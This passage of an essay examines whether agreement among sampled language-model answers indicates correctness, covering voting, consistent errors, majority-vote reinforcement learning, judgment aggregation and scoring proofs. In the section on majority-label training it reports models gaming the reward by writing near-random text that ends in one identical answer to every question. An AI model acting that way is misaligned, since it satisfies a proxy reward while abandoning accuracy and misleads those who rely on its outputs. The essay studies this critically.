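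Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found much less overlap. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer. This result is compatible with Ding's because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, with three wrong options to choose from, while Tan and colleagues included questions that the larger Llama model answered correctly. Asking a second model can therefore expose many consistent errors, but its agreement isn't fully independent confirmation.

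### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Such models usually also differ from others in training and size, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reasoning on agreement. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off without changing its weights (the numbers learned in training). Althoubi drew eight samples per problem from Qwen3 at two sizes, each with reasoning on and off, and from four other models. The 1,171 problems came from five benchmarks, giving 74,944 samples.

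To measure how concentrated the errors are, Althoubi defines a *collision index*, the chance that two wrong samples drawn at random from the same problem give the same answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose six of eight samples on the cycling question are wrong, four answering 40 and two answering 45. Of the 30 ordered pairs of wrong samples, 12 match on 40 and 2 match on 45, so the index is 14/30, or 0.47. It would be 1 if all six answers were the same and 0 if all six differed. The table shows the average index over problems with at least two wrong samples.

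| Benchmark | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about one time in a thousand. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since they involve only two sizes of one model, and several of the individual differences could be noise. A preference for certain answer letters doesn't easily explain the multiple-choice results, because the weights and options were the same in both modes.

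A reasoning model makes fewer errors, so its index may be higher simply because the problems it still gets wrong have an especially tempting wrong answer. To test this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes produced at least two errors. This left too few problems to use in one of the ten comparisons. In the other nine, the index was still higher with reasoning on, and the median difference hardly changed (0.124 instead of 0.133).

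More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also leaves fewer problems on which the concentration matters. If more than half the samples are right, the vote is right however the wrong answers are distributed. Fewer than half the samples were right on 36.9 percent of problems with reasoning off, and on 13.6 percent with it on. That 13.6 percent includes problems that no sample got right, where voting can't help.

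The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of taking one removed about a quarter of the errors, both for models that reasoned and for those that didn't. Accuracy rose less for the reasoning models (1.1 percentage points, against 3.5 for the others) because they had far fewer errors to remove. When only a minority of samples was right, the vote was still correct 9.8 percent of the time for reasoning models and 14.4 percent for the others. That difference is in the expected direction but could be chance.

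### Errors that more samples can't expose

Tan and colleagues studied consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and school science questions. For each question, they generated one answer by greedy decoding and 15 more at temperature 0.5, and counted an error as consistent only if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. This suggests that as models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may be consistent.

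They also tested how well several methods distinguish errors from correct answers. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors across four models and two datasets. On consistent errors, its AUROCs ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and six of the eight were below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

This failure follows almost directly from the definition. A consistent error has a semantic entropy of zero, so it can tie with a correct answer but never look more uncertain. The two scores slightly above 0.5 presumably come from details of the calculation. The experiment confirms that semantic entropy can't detect consistent errors, but we learn little from it about how well the method works overall, because that depends on how many errors are consistent.

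A model's internal activations can help detect consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained classifiers on these activations and got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on such errors when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Adding the activations of a second model reading the same answer raised the AUROCs to between 0.81 and 0.93. Both methods need labelled examples.

Repeated answers can be even less informative when they come from one unfinished response. Some systems save computation by interrupting a model's reasoning at intervals, asking for its current answer, and stopping once several answers in a row match. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested this in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, using 1,500 responses to MATH-500 problems. When three consecutive answers first agreed, they were right 50.5 percent of the time, while the finished responses were right 90.7 percent of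 the time. The repeated answers aren't independent samples because they depend on the same partial reasoning. Their agreement may only mean that the model hasn't reached the step that would change its answer.

### When voting lowers accuracy, and when it helps

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna drew at least 64 samples from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Voting over 64 samples gave lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama. Yet voting raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama.

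Voting can raise average accuracy while making the result worse on most questions, because it can gain more on each question it helps than it loses on each one it hurts. Suppose that on 60 percent of questions the correct answer has probability 0.2 and trails a wrong one, while on the other 40 percent it has probability 0.5 and leads. A vote over many samples loses 20 percentage points of accuracy on each question in the larger group and gains 50 on each in the smaller one, so average accuracy rises from 32 to 40 percent.

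The headline figure is less serious than it sounds. A vote that is right on 37 percent of questions is wrong on most of them, and where single samples were occasionally right on those questions, voting removes that small chance, a loss that would matter little to most users. The finding matters more to anyone hoping to identify in advance which questions not to vote on. Bahuguna tried a rule that accepted the most common of eight answers if at least 75 percent agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. For Qwen, this gave 36.8 percent accuracy, practically the same as always voting over 64, with 37 percent fewer samples.

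The token probabilities didn't help choose between disagreeing samples. When a Qwen sample's answer differed from the majority's, the model still typically gave that letter a probability hundreds of millions of times higher than the next option's. By the time the model writes the letter, the reasoning has apparently already determined the answer. Samples therefore differ mainly in their reasoning, and each gives its own answer a high probability. Althoubi found a similar result with many more models. None of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset improved significantly on a plain vote.

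A good deal of evidence also supports agreement as a sign of correctness. Agreement correlated positively with correctness in all twelve of Ding's comparisons, including the ones with the worst calibration. In Althoubi's tests, it separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.96 on MATH-500 for Qwen3, and between 0.80 and 0.89 on the other benchmarks. Reasoning lowered the scores only slightly.

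Agreement is also useful for deciding how many samples to draw. Ding found that stopping once the samples agreed would have used 60 percent fewer samples with no increase in errors. This works even when agreement is a poor guide to correctness, because further samples would usually have given the same answer.

Multiple-choice tests can make agreement look worse than it is. A model that guesses will sometimes be right, and no signal from the model itself can separate its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones. Suppose a model with accuracy $a$ knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses uniformly on the rest, with a chance $c$ of being right. Then $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$, and Althoubi shows that no confidence signal can have an AUROC above

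$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{(1-K)c}{a}$$

The first term is the share of correct answers that the model knew, which a perfect signal would rank above every error. The second is the share it guessed, which tie with the errors and so count half. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6 percent of GPQA's four-option questions, so it would have known only 18 percent of the answers, which puts the ceiling at 0.73. Its agreement score of 0.605 is still weak, but closer to the best possible score than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

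### Training a model to agree with itself

If agreement is evidence of correctness, developers can also use it to train a model on questions that have no answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *TTRL* with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely. They drew 64 samples for each question and used the majority answer as the label. A response got a reward of 1 if its answer matched the label and 0 otherwise.

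With many samples, the expected reward on a prompt $x$ is the probability of the model's most common answer, $\max_a m(a \mid x)$. This doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the model always gives the same answer, even a wrong one.

Suppose the leading answer has probability 0.45 and the runner-up 0.40, and each round of training doubles the leader's odds. After three rounds, the leader's probability is 0.87 and the runner-up's is 0.10. The samples now agree far more often, but the accuracy of a single sample has nearly doubled only if the leader is correct; if the runner-up is correct, accuracy has fallen to about a quarter of its starting value. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop and reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

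The reported gains are nevertheless large. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME problems without their answers, and its accuracy on those problems rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. With the same method, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 46.7 to 83.4 percent. But on GPQA its accuracy fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent, and the other models tested gained only one to five points. *Learning on the Job* (2025) reports that majority-vote training also worked well as a final stage, after training on related problems with known answers.

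Zuo and colleagues also found that trained models could do better than the original model's majority vote. If training only sharpened the answer distribution on each question separately, the trained model could not beat that vote. Training on one question must therefore have improved the model's reasoning on others, so that some wrong majorities became right and later labels were better. But better accuracy doesn't prove that the labels were good. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier researchers got improvements even from spurious rewards, so some of the gain may come from drawing out abilities the model already had.

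Longer training can destroy the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority labels on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on other problems. When the model was trained on two of the sets, its best accuracy matched that of a model trained with the correct answers. On the third, about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question.

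Shafayat and colleagues explain that this behaviour maximises the reward, because a model that gives every question the same answer always agrees with itself. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem, which has an agreement rate of 1 on every question and almost no accuracy. Agreement may have been good evidence of correctness before training, but it no longer was afterwards, because the training rewarded agreement directly.

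One remedy is to stop training when accuracy on a small labelled set is highest. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Don't Peek at the Answer* to give majority-vote training its best chance. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 29.5 to 41.4 percent with majority labels and to 43.9 percent with the correct answers. Their own method also rewards agreement, but it excludes the answer's tokens from the training update so that the model can't just learn to write a popular answer. It reached 43.3 percent and remained stable throughout their training runs. Because the reward still doesn't depend on correctness, the model could in principle learn reasoning that leads to a popular wrong answer.

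Preventing collapse doesn't correct the labels. Drawing more samples makes the label more likely to be the model's modal answer, but that answer may be wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that identifying the questions where the modal answer is wrong generally requires outside supervision, so their method addresses only errors caused by having too few samples. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* instead gives more weight to answers that pass a check with an external tool, which can change the label even when most samples agree on a wrong answer.

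## Why do these arguments not carry over to proofs?

Majority voting, Bayesian updating and entropy all rely on counting matching answers. When a user asks a language model to prove a theorem, the answer is a whole proof, which is valid if every step follows from the premises and the earlier steps. It is hard even to define when two proofs match, and the matches that a program can count are weak evidence of validity.

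### Every sample reaches the same conclusion

When a model is asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes, one sample may contain roughly Euclid's proof. The product of the first $n$ primes, plus one, leaves a remainder of one when divided by any of those primes, so all its prime factors are new, and no finite list can contain every prime. Another sample may start in the same way but contain the claim that this number is itself prime. That is false for the first six primes, because $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 5 \cdot 7 \cdot 11 \cdot 13 + 1 = 30{,}031 = 59 \cdot 509$. The second proof is therefore invalid, although its conclusion is true.

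Both samples, like nearly all others, end with the statement that there are infinitely many primes, because the prompt supplied that conclusion. The agreement rate is therefore close to 1 and the entropy close to 0, whether or not the proofs are valid. In Bayesian terms, a sample is equally likely to end in the theorem whether its proof is valid or invalid. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, and forty matching conclusions do not change the odds that a proof is valid.

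If the prompt asks the model to prove *or disprove* a statement, the samples can disagree about the conclusion. Counting them is then ordinary voting on a yes-or-no question, and a majority can be evidence that the statement is true. But the samples that conclude "true" include both Euclid's argument and the faulty version, so a large majority doesn't establish that any particular proof is valid.

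Comparing whole texts has the opposite problem. If a model chooses between two equally likely wordings at just thirty points in a proof, it can produce $2^{30}$ different texts, or about a billion. Forty samples form 780 pairs, and the chance that any pair matches is less than one in a million. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) approximates the chance that two voters agree as

$$P(\text{agree}) \approx \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|} + \delta,$$

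where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of equally likely answers and $\delta$ allows for weak correlation from context that the voters share. For a set of answers as large as all possible proof texts, the first term is practically zero.

To hold a vote among proofs, we would need a rule between these extremes for when two different texts count as the same proof. A question with a short answer usually determines the rule, since 25 and 25.0 are the same number, but a request for a proof does not, and reasonable rules give different results. For example, a variant of Euclid's argument adds one to $n! = 1 \cdot 2 \cdots n$. Any prime factor of $n! + 1$ is larger than $n$, so there is always a prime larger than $n$. One reader might call this Euclid's proof because it also adds one to a number that all the small primes divide, while another might call it a new proof because it constructs a different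 number.

A rule that groups proofs by their main idea would also group Euclid's valid proof with the faulty one. Semantic entropy groups answers that imply each other, but strict logical implication would put all theorems in one group, because they all follow from the axioms and so, given the axioms, imply each other.

Translating the proofs into a formal language would not produce a single standard form either. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) discusses an argument by the philosopher Fenner Tanswell that mathematicians can generally formalise one informal proof in many ways, and often in different systems. Two samples with the same informal argument could therefore have formal versions that don't match.

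A useful rule for grouping proofs must at least never group a valid proof with an invalid one. Otherwise the largest group could win the vote and still contain invalid proofs. To confirm that a rule has this property, we need another way to determine which proofs are valid, which is what the vote was supposed to provide. Researchers have nevertheless devised scores for partial agreement between proofs, and experiments must determine whether these scores work.

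### One bad step is enough

A proof is valid only if all its steps are. If a proof has thirty steps and each is right with independent probability 0.98, the whole proof is valid with probability

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55.$$

This assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which may not be true of real errors. With the same error rate per step, the probability that a proof is valid could be as low as 0.40, if no proof contains more than one error, or as high as 0.98, if every proof with an error has one at every step.

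Voting would correct independent errors if we could match the proofs step by step. Suppose every sample has the same thirty steps in the same order, and each step has one right version and one wrong version. With three samples, the wrong version gets a majority at a given step with probability 0.0012. A proof built from the majority versions is then valid with probability 0.97, compared with 0.55 for a single sample.

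The result changes if the model usually gets one step wrong. Suppose its probability of getting that step right is 0.3, and 0.98 for each of the other 29. A single sample is then valid 17 percent of the time. Voting on each step with three samples raises this to 21 percent, because it corrects occasional errors in the other steps. With 101 samples, the other 29 steps are nearly certain to be right, but the probability of a valid proof is practically zero because the wrong version of the difficult step wins almost every vote.

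If every sample contains the same mistake, no voting rule can remove it. For example, if forty samples all assert that Euclid's number is prime, that step has unanimous support. An answer key would expose a consistent error on a short-answer question, but a proof with a consistent gap can still have a true conclusion, so comparing the conclusion with known results won't expose the gap. Samples that share a subtle gap would all be apparent proofs that have no obvious errors but may later turn out to be fallacious. Weatherall and Wolfson mention the philosopher Silvia De Toffoli's term for such a proof, "simil-proof".

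### Steps that are right only in their own proof

The calculation with aligned steps also assumed that we could take a step from one proof and put it into another. Often we can't, because steps depend on choices made earlier. Consider the inequality

$$(a+b)\left(\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}\right) \ge 4 \quad \text{for all positive } a \text{ and } b.$$

Multiplying $a$ and $b$ by the same positive number leaves the left side unchanged, so a proof may begin by fixing the scale, which mathematicians call normalising. There are at least two convenient ways to do it:

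- Set $a = 1$. The left side becomes $2 + b + 1/b$, and $b + 1/b$ is never less than 2.
- Set $a + b = 1$. The left side becomes $1/a + 1/b = 1/(ab)$, and $ab$ is never more than $1/4$.

Both proofs are valid, but a step from one may not hold in the other. For example, with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the left side is 4.5, but $1/(ab)$ is 0.5. A proof that uses both normalisations, $a = 1$ and $a + b = 1$, implies that $b = 0$, which contradicts the assumption that $b$ is positive. Any claim follows from a contradiction, including the false claim that the left side is always at least 5.

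A pool of ten valid proofs might contain four that set $a = 1$, four that set $a + b = 1$, and two that multiply out the brackets without normalising. A program that assembles a new proof from every step found in at least four of the ten will include both normalisations, so the new proof will be invalid even though all ten originals are valid. This can't happen in a vote on short answers, because the winner is always an answer that some sample gave. Proofs by cases and by contradiction carry the same risk, since they contain steps that hold only under a temporary assumption.

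A stricter program could keep only the steps found in more than half of the proofs. Any two of these steps must occur together in at least one proof, so they can't contradict each other if every proof is consistent. But three of these steps may not all occur in any one proof, so they can be inconsistent when taken together.

### Voting on statements one at a time

Suppose a proof involves an integer $n$, and three samples judge whether $n$ is divisible by 2 (statement A), by 3 (statement B) and by 6 (statement C). C is true if and only if A and B are both true.

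| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | true | true | true |
| Sample 2 | true | false | false |
| Sample 3 | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |

Each sample is consistent, but the majority answers are that $n$ is divisible by 2 and by 3 but not by 6. Any two of these answers are compatible, and some sample contains both, but all three together are contradictory.

*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) traces the modern study of this pattern to work on courts by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. A defendant is liable for breach of contract if and only if the defendant was obliged not to do something and did it. If three judges divide as in the table, a majority vote on liability clears the defendant, but majority votes on the two premises imply liability. List explains that majority voting can fail in this way whenever the statements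 under judgment and their negations include three or more that are inconsistent together but become consistent if any one is dropped. Proofs contain many such sets, because whenever a step needs two earlier statements to reach its conclusion, those two statements and the denial of the conclusion form one.

Changing the voting rule does not solve the problem in general. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove an impossibility theorem for any group of two or more voters who judge at least two statements A and B, their conjunction "A and B", and its negation. They place three conditions on the rule that turns individual judgments into collective ones:

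- *Universal domain*: the rule accepts every possible combination of individual judgments, as long as each voter's own set is complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- *Anonymity*: swapping voters makes no difference to the result.
- *Systematicity*: the collective judgment on a statement depends only on the individual judgments on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

A set is complete if, for every statement, it contains either that statement or its negation. It is deductively closed if it contains every statement under consideration that follows from its members. The theorem is that no rule satisfying the three conditions always produces a collective set that is complete, consistent and deductively closed.

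Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the rule accepts a proposition can depend only on how many voters accept it. With an even number of voters, half may accept A and half reject it. A and its negation then have equal support, so the rule must accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

In the table's three-voter example, let C stand for "A and B". A, B and the negation of C have two supporters each, and their opposites have one each. The rule has to accept exactly one statement from each pair, so it accepts either the three statements with two supporters (A, B and not C) or the three with one (not A, not B and C). Both sets are contradictory. Larger odd groups can be formed by adding pairs of voters, one who accepts A, B and C and one who rejects all three. Each pair adds one supporter to every statement and to every negation, so the argument still works.

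A group can escape the theorem by giving up one of its requirements, and List and Pettit examine several ways to do so. If it gives up anonymity, one voter can decide everything, which for a language model means using one sample and ignoring the others. If it gives up systematicity, it can vote on a few premises and derive the rest, but then somebody has to choose the premises, and the derivation is itself a proof that may contain errors.

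A group can also give up completeness and accept only statements with very high support. With $k$ statements, a threshold of more than $(k-1)/k$ guarantees consistency. Fewer than $1/k$ of the voters reject each accepted statement, so the voters who reject any of them make up less than the whole group, and at least one voter accepts them all. With thirty statements and forty samples, each accepted statement would need support from at least 39 samples. Many statements would have neither enough support nor enough opposition for a decision. The threshold also doesn't exclude a gap that all forty samples accept.

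Combining numerical estimates can produce inconsistent results, just as combining true-or-false judgments can. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which must be the product of the other two. Each expert's estimates satisfy this constraint, but the medians do not. The median output per worker is 106,000 euros and the median number of workers is 26 million, which gives a product of 2,756 billion euros, but the median GDP is 2,900 billion. Dietrich and List prove a new impossibility theorem that covers such cases. One of its conditions is that each quantity is judged separately, which they consider open to dispute. This condition is plainly unsuitable for proofs, because whether a step is right can depend on what came before it.

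Voting on complete sets of judgments avoids contradictions, because the winning set is one that a voter submitted and is itself consistent. For proofs, this would mean voting on whole texts, which almost never match.

Dietrich and List also extend Condorcet's jury theorem to several connected issues, with a more favourable result. If the theorem's conditions hold on every true-or-false issue, contradictions become rare as the group grows, because the majority approaches the truth and the truth is consistent. So voting on separate statements could work for a model that is competent on each one. That assumption fails at any step that most samples get wrong.

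A collection of true statements is not necessarily a proof. "30 is divisible by 6" and "there are infinitely many primes" are both true, but the first gives no reason to believe the second. Voting on whether each statement is true does not test whether the statements support each other.

### Several arguments for one theorem

Mathematicians do become more confident in a theorem when several independent arguments point to it, and they have good reason to. Wolpert and Kinney (2020), in *Noisy Deductive Reasoning*, give a Bayesian account. They model mathematics as a process that can make random errors, and assume that mathematicians' present beliefs match the probabilities of the conclusions that mathematicians will eventually reach. Let $T$ be the statement that the theorem is true, and let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be lines of reasoning, each a set of claims. Their result has the same form as the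 witness formula, with a separate likelihood ratio for each line of reasoning:

$$\frac{P(T \mid c_1, \dots, c_n)}{P(\neg T \mid c_1, \dots, c_n)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\neg T)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\alpha_i}{\beta_i}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the probability that mathematicians will accept the claims in $c_i$ if the theorem is true, given that they accept the earlier lines of reasoning, and $\beta_i$ is the corresponding probability if it is false. (One equation in the essay sets $\alpha_i/\beta_i$ equal to the odds of the theorem before $c_i$ comes in. That is a slip, since the ratio is the factor by which the odds change, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it.)

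If the theorem starts with a probability of one half and each of three arguments has a ratio of 3, its probability rises to 27/28, or 96 percent. Each ratio has to be calculated given the earlier arguments. If $c_2$ merely rewords $c_1$, anyone who accepts $c_1$ will accept $c_2$ whether or not the theorem is true, so the ratio is one and the probability stays the same. Forty samples that all use Euclid's construction therefore provide little more evidence than one, while a proof by a quite different method would add much more.

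However, these odds are for the theorem, not for any of the proofs. Let $V$ be the statement that a particular proof is valid, and assume its premises are true. A valid proof then guarantees a true theorem, so

$$P(V \mid T) = \frac{P(V)}{P(T)}.$$

Suppose the thirty-step proof is valid with probability 0.55 and its theorem is true with probability 0.90. If other arguments made the theorem certain, the probability that this proof is valid would rise only to 0.61, provided those arguments bear on the proof only through the truth of the theorem. If the theorem was certain from the start, as in a textbook exercise, the probability wouldn't rise. For example, a proof that there are infinitely many primes is still invalid if it wrongly claims that 30,031 is prime, even though many other proofs of the theorem are valid.

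Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, start from a puzzle that goes back to the philosopher David Hume. If each step of a proof has a one in a thousand chance of error, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain a mistake. So why are mathematicians so confident in long proofs? Part of the explanation is that different lines of reasoning often lead to the same claim. With an error probability of $\varepsilon$ per step, a single chain of $2k$ steps fails with probability $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^{2k}$. Two independent chains of $k$ steps to the same conclusion both fail with probability

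$$\left(1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k\right)^2.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $k = 350$, this lowers the chance of failure from 50 percent to 9 percent, since at least one of the two shorter chains is sound with probability 91 percent. But the probability that a particular one is sound is 70 percent, the same as if it were the only chain.

Viteri and DeDeo extend the idea to networks of claims. In their model, belief in a claim depends on both the claims that support it and the claims it supports. We trust the axioms of arithmetic partly because they imply that 1 + 1 = 2. Errors compound along any one path through the network, but the number of paths can grow just as quickly. At a critical level of reliability per step, the two effects balance, and belief jumps from uncertainty to near certainty.

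They applied the model to networks from four human texts and from 48 proofs written with the help of Coq, a proof checker that verifies every step of a proof in a formal language. With an error rate of one in a hundred per step, the average belief in the final theorem was 0.989 for the four-colour theorem, whose network had 12,407 claims. A single chain of that length would almost certainly contain an error. For the human texts, the average belief was above 0.999 for Euclid's geometry, 0.941 for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and 0.906 for Spinoza's *Ethics*.

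The *Ethics* is a seventeenth-century work of philosophy set out like a geometry textbook. Few philosophers today would regard its arguments as proofs, yet the model assigns its final proposition a probability of 0.906, so that probability evidently doesn't measure validity. Viteri and DeDeo don't claim that it does. They present the model as a description of how fallible people form beliefs, true or false, and note that disbelief can spread through a network as easily as belief.

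When belief in a conclusion strengthens belief in its premises, it can also hide errors. Viteri and DeDeo mention that proofs of Euler's formula relating the corners, edges and faces of a solid had gaps that survived for a long time because the steps seemed intuitively true. Readers who are already sure of a theorem have less reason to search its proof for gaps. Agreement among samples could likewise lead a user to think that a proof needs no checking.

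### Respect for proofs

A single valid proof settles a question, no matter how many bad arguments surround it. Researchers who study *heuristic estimators* have turned this into a formal condition. Mathematicians often make good estimates of quantities even when they can prove very little about them. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether a program could do the same. The program would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and return a best estimate that further arguments could change.

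*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$, which the program adds up. With no information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its expected value is 4.5 and the estimate for the sum of all twenty is 90. A proof that the sixth digit of $\sqrt{101}$ is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. After proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, the correct sum.

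One of the properties that Christiano, Neyman and Xu want such a program to have is *respect for proofs*. Write $\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}$ for the estimate. If $\pi$ is a proof that a quantity $X$ is at least zero, there must be a corresponding argument $\pi_*$ such that

$$\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \pi_*, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all further arguments } \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n.$$

Once the program has the proof, no other argument can push the estimate below zero.

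The agreement rate does not respect proofs. If a model is asked 40 times to prove or disprove a true statement, and one sample contains a valid proof while the other 39 conclude that the statement is false, the agreement rate is 0.975 in favour of "false". A program that respects proofs would have to treat the statement as true. If all 40 samples contain the same invalid proof, the agreement rate is 1, although no sample has proved the statement.

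A second property on their list is that repeating an argument must not change the estimate. Vote counting violates this by design because it measures repetition. Repetition provides information about the model that produced the samples, but the fortieth copy of an argument adds no new reason to accept its conclusion.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties in all, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator that satisfied every one. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, obtained a partial result for Boolean circuits, which are networks of logical operations that turn a string of bits into a single 0 or 1. The quantity to estimate is the share $p(C)$ of inputs for which a circuit $C$ outputs 1. In this setting, an estimator $G$ respects proofs if an efficient program can convert any proof that

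$$\sum_i a_i\, p(C_i) \le b$$

into an argument that forces the estimates to obey the same inequality, whatever other arguments $G$ receives.

Neyman gives an efficient algorithm that respects proofs and is linear, meaning that its estimate for a circuit is always the average of its estimates with one input bit fixed at 0 and at 1. However, its estimates of a share can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Neyman proves that no efficient algorithm can respect proofs, be linear and keep these estimates between 0 and 1 unless two classes of computational problems, P and PP, are equal, which would also imply that P = NP.

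The algorithm respects proofs because it first checks every argument it receives. If an argument is a valid proof of an inequality, the algorithm adds that inequality to the constraints that its estimates must satisfy. It discards all other arguments. A single valid proof is therefore enough to constrain the estimates, no matter how many invalid proofs the algorithm also receives or how often they are repeated.

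## What happens when agreement is used to judge proofs?

Liu and Fang, whose citations for the theory of self-consistency proved unreliable, rely mainly on how often an argument recurs across samples, a frequency that Neyman's algorithm ignores. Their method, structured self-consistency, looks for agreement inside proofs as well as in final answers, because they expect correct statements to appear in most samples and hallucinated ones to vary.

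### Scores for statements, links and whole arguments

Take $k$ sampled proofs $y_1, \dots, y_k$ of the same theorem. The score of a statement $s$ is the share of proofs that contain it:

$$\text{SC}(s) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}(s \in y_i)$$

This is the agreement rate for one line of a proof. It compares versions of the line by similarity in meaning, so different wordings can count as the same.

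Liu and Fang also turn each proof into a graph $G_i$. Its nodes are the statements $V_i$, and its edges $E_i$ run from each statement to those that depend on it. The score of a link from $s$ to $s'$ is again a share:

$$\text{SC}(s, s') = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\left((s, s') \in E_i\right)$$

For whole arguments, they take every pair of graphs, find the largest part that the two have in common (the maximum common subgraph, or MCS), and divide its size by the number of distinct statements in the pair. The average over all pairs is

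$$\Psi = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{|\text{MCS}(G_i, G_j)|}{|V_i \cup V_j|}$$

The overall score $\Lambda$ combines $\Psi$ with a score based on the entropy $H$ of the sampled responses:

$$\Lambda = \alpha \Psi + (1 - \alpha)\left(1 - \frac{H}{\log k}\right)$$

Suppose Euclid's proof takes ten statements, and a faulty version differs only in claiming that Euclid's number is itself prime. The two share nine of eleven distinct statements, so their similarity is 0.82. A valid proof by a different method might share only two of eighteen distinct statements with Euclid's, so their similarity would be 0.11. By this measure, Euclid's proof is much closer to the faulty version than to the other valid proof.

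Four identical copies of the faulty proof have $\Psi = 1$ and zero entropy, so $\Lambda$ is 1, the highest possible score. Four valid proofs that differ from each other as much as those in the example have $\Psi = 0.11$ and the maximum entropy. With $\alpha = 0.5$, their score is 0.06. Liu and Fang prove that $\Lambda$ reaches its maximum only when all responses are identical. They call this the "Entropy-Correctness Relationship", but correctness appears in neither the statement nor the proof.

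The method also stops sampling once the score $\Lambda$ passes a threshold, so it will draw the fewest samples from a model that repeats one invalid proof and the most from a model that finds many valid proofs. Liu and Fang acknowledge that the method may miss wrong reasoning that recurs across samples, which they call "collective hallucination".

For theorem proving they add a term that has nothing to do with agreement:

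$$\text{SC}_{\text{theorem}} = \beta \cdot \text{SC}_{\text{proof}} + (1 - \beta) \cdot \text{Sound}$$

$\text{SC}_{\text{proof}}$ measures how similar the proofs are, and $\text{Sound}$ is supposed to verify that each step follows from its premises. Liu and Fang give no formula for $\text{Sound}$. If it is the share of valid steps and $\beta$ is 0.5, identical proofs with one invalid step in ten score 0.95, while the varied valid proofs score 0.56. A reliable soundness check would identify the valid proofs by itself, and averaging it with agreement can rank invalid proofs above them.

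### The theorems behind the method

Liu and Fang begin with a bound on majority votes. If each sample is wrong with probability $\tau < 0.5$, a majority of $k$ samples is wrong with probability at most $e^{-k(1-2\tau)^2/2}$. This is the voting bound that uses only the margin, with a margin of $1 - 2\tau$, and it implies that an error probability of at most $\delta$ requires no more than

$$k = \frac{2 \ln(1/\delta)}{(1 - 2\tau)^2}$$

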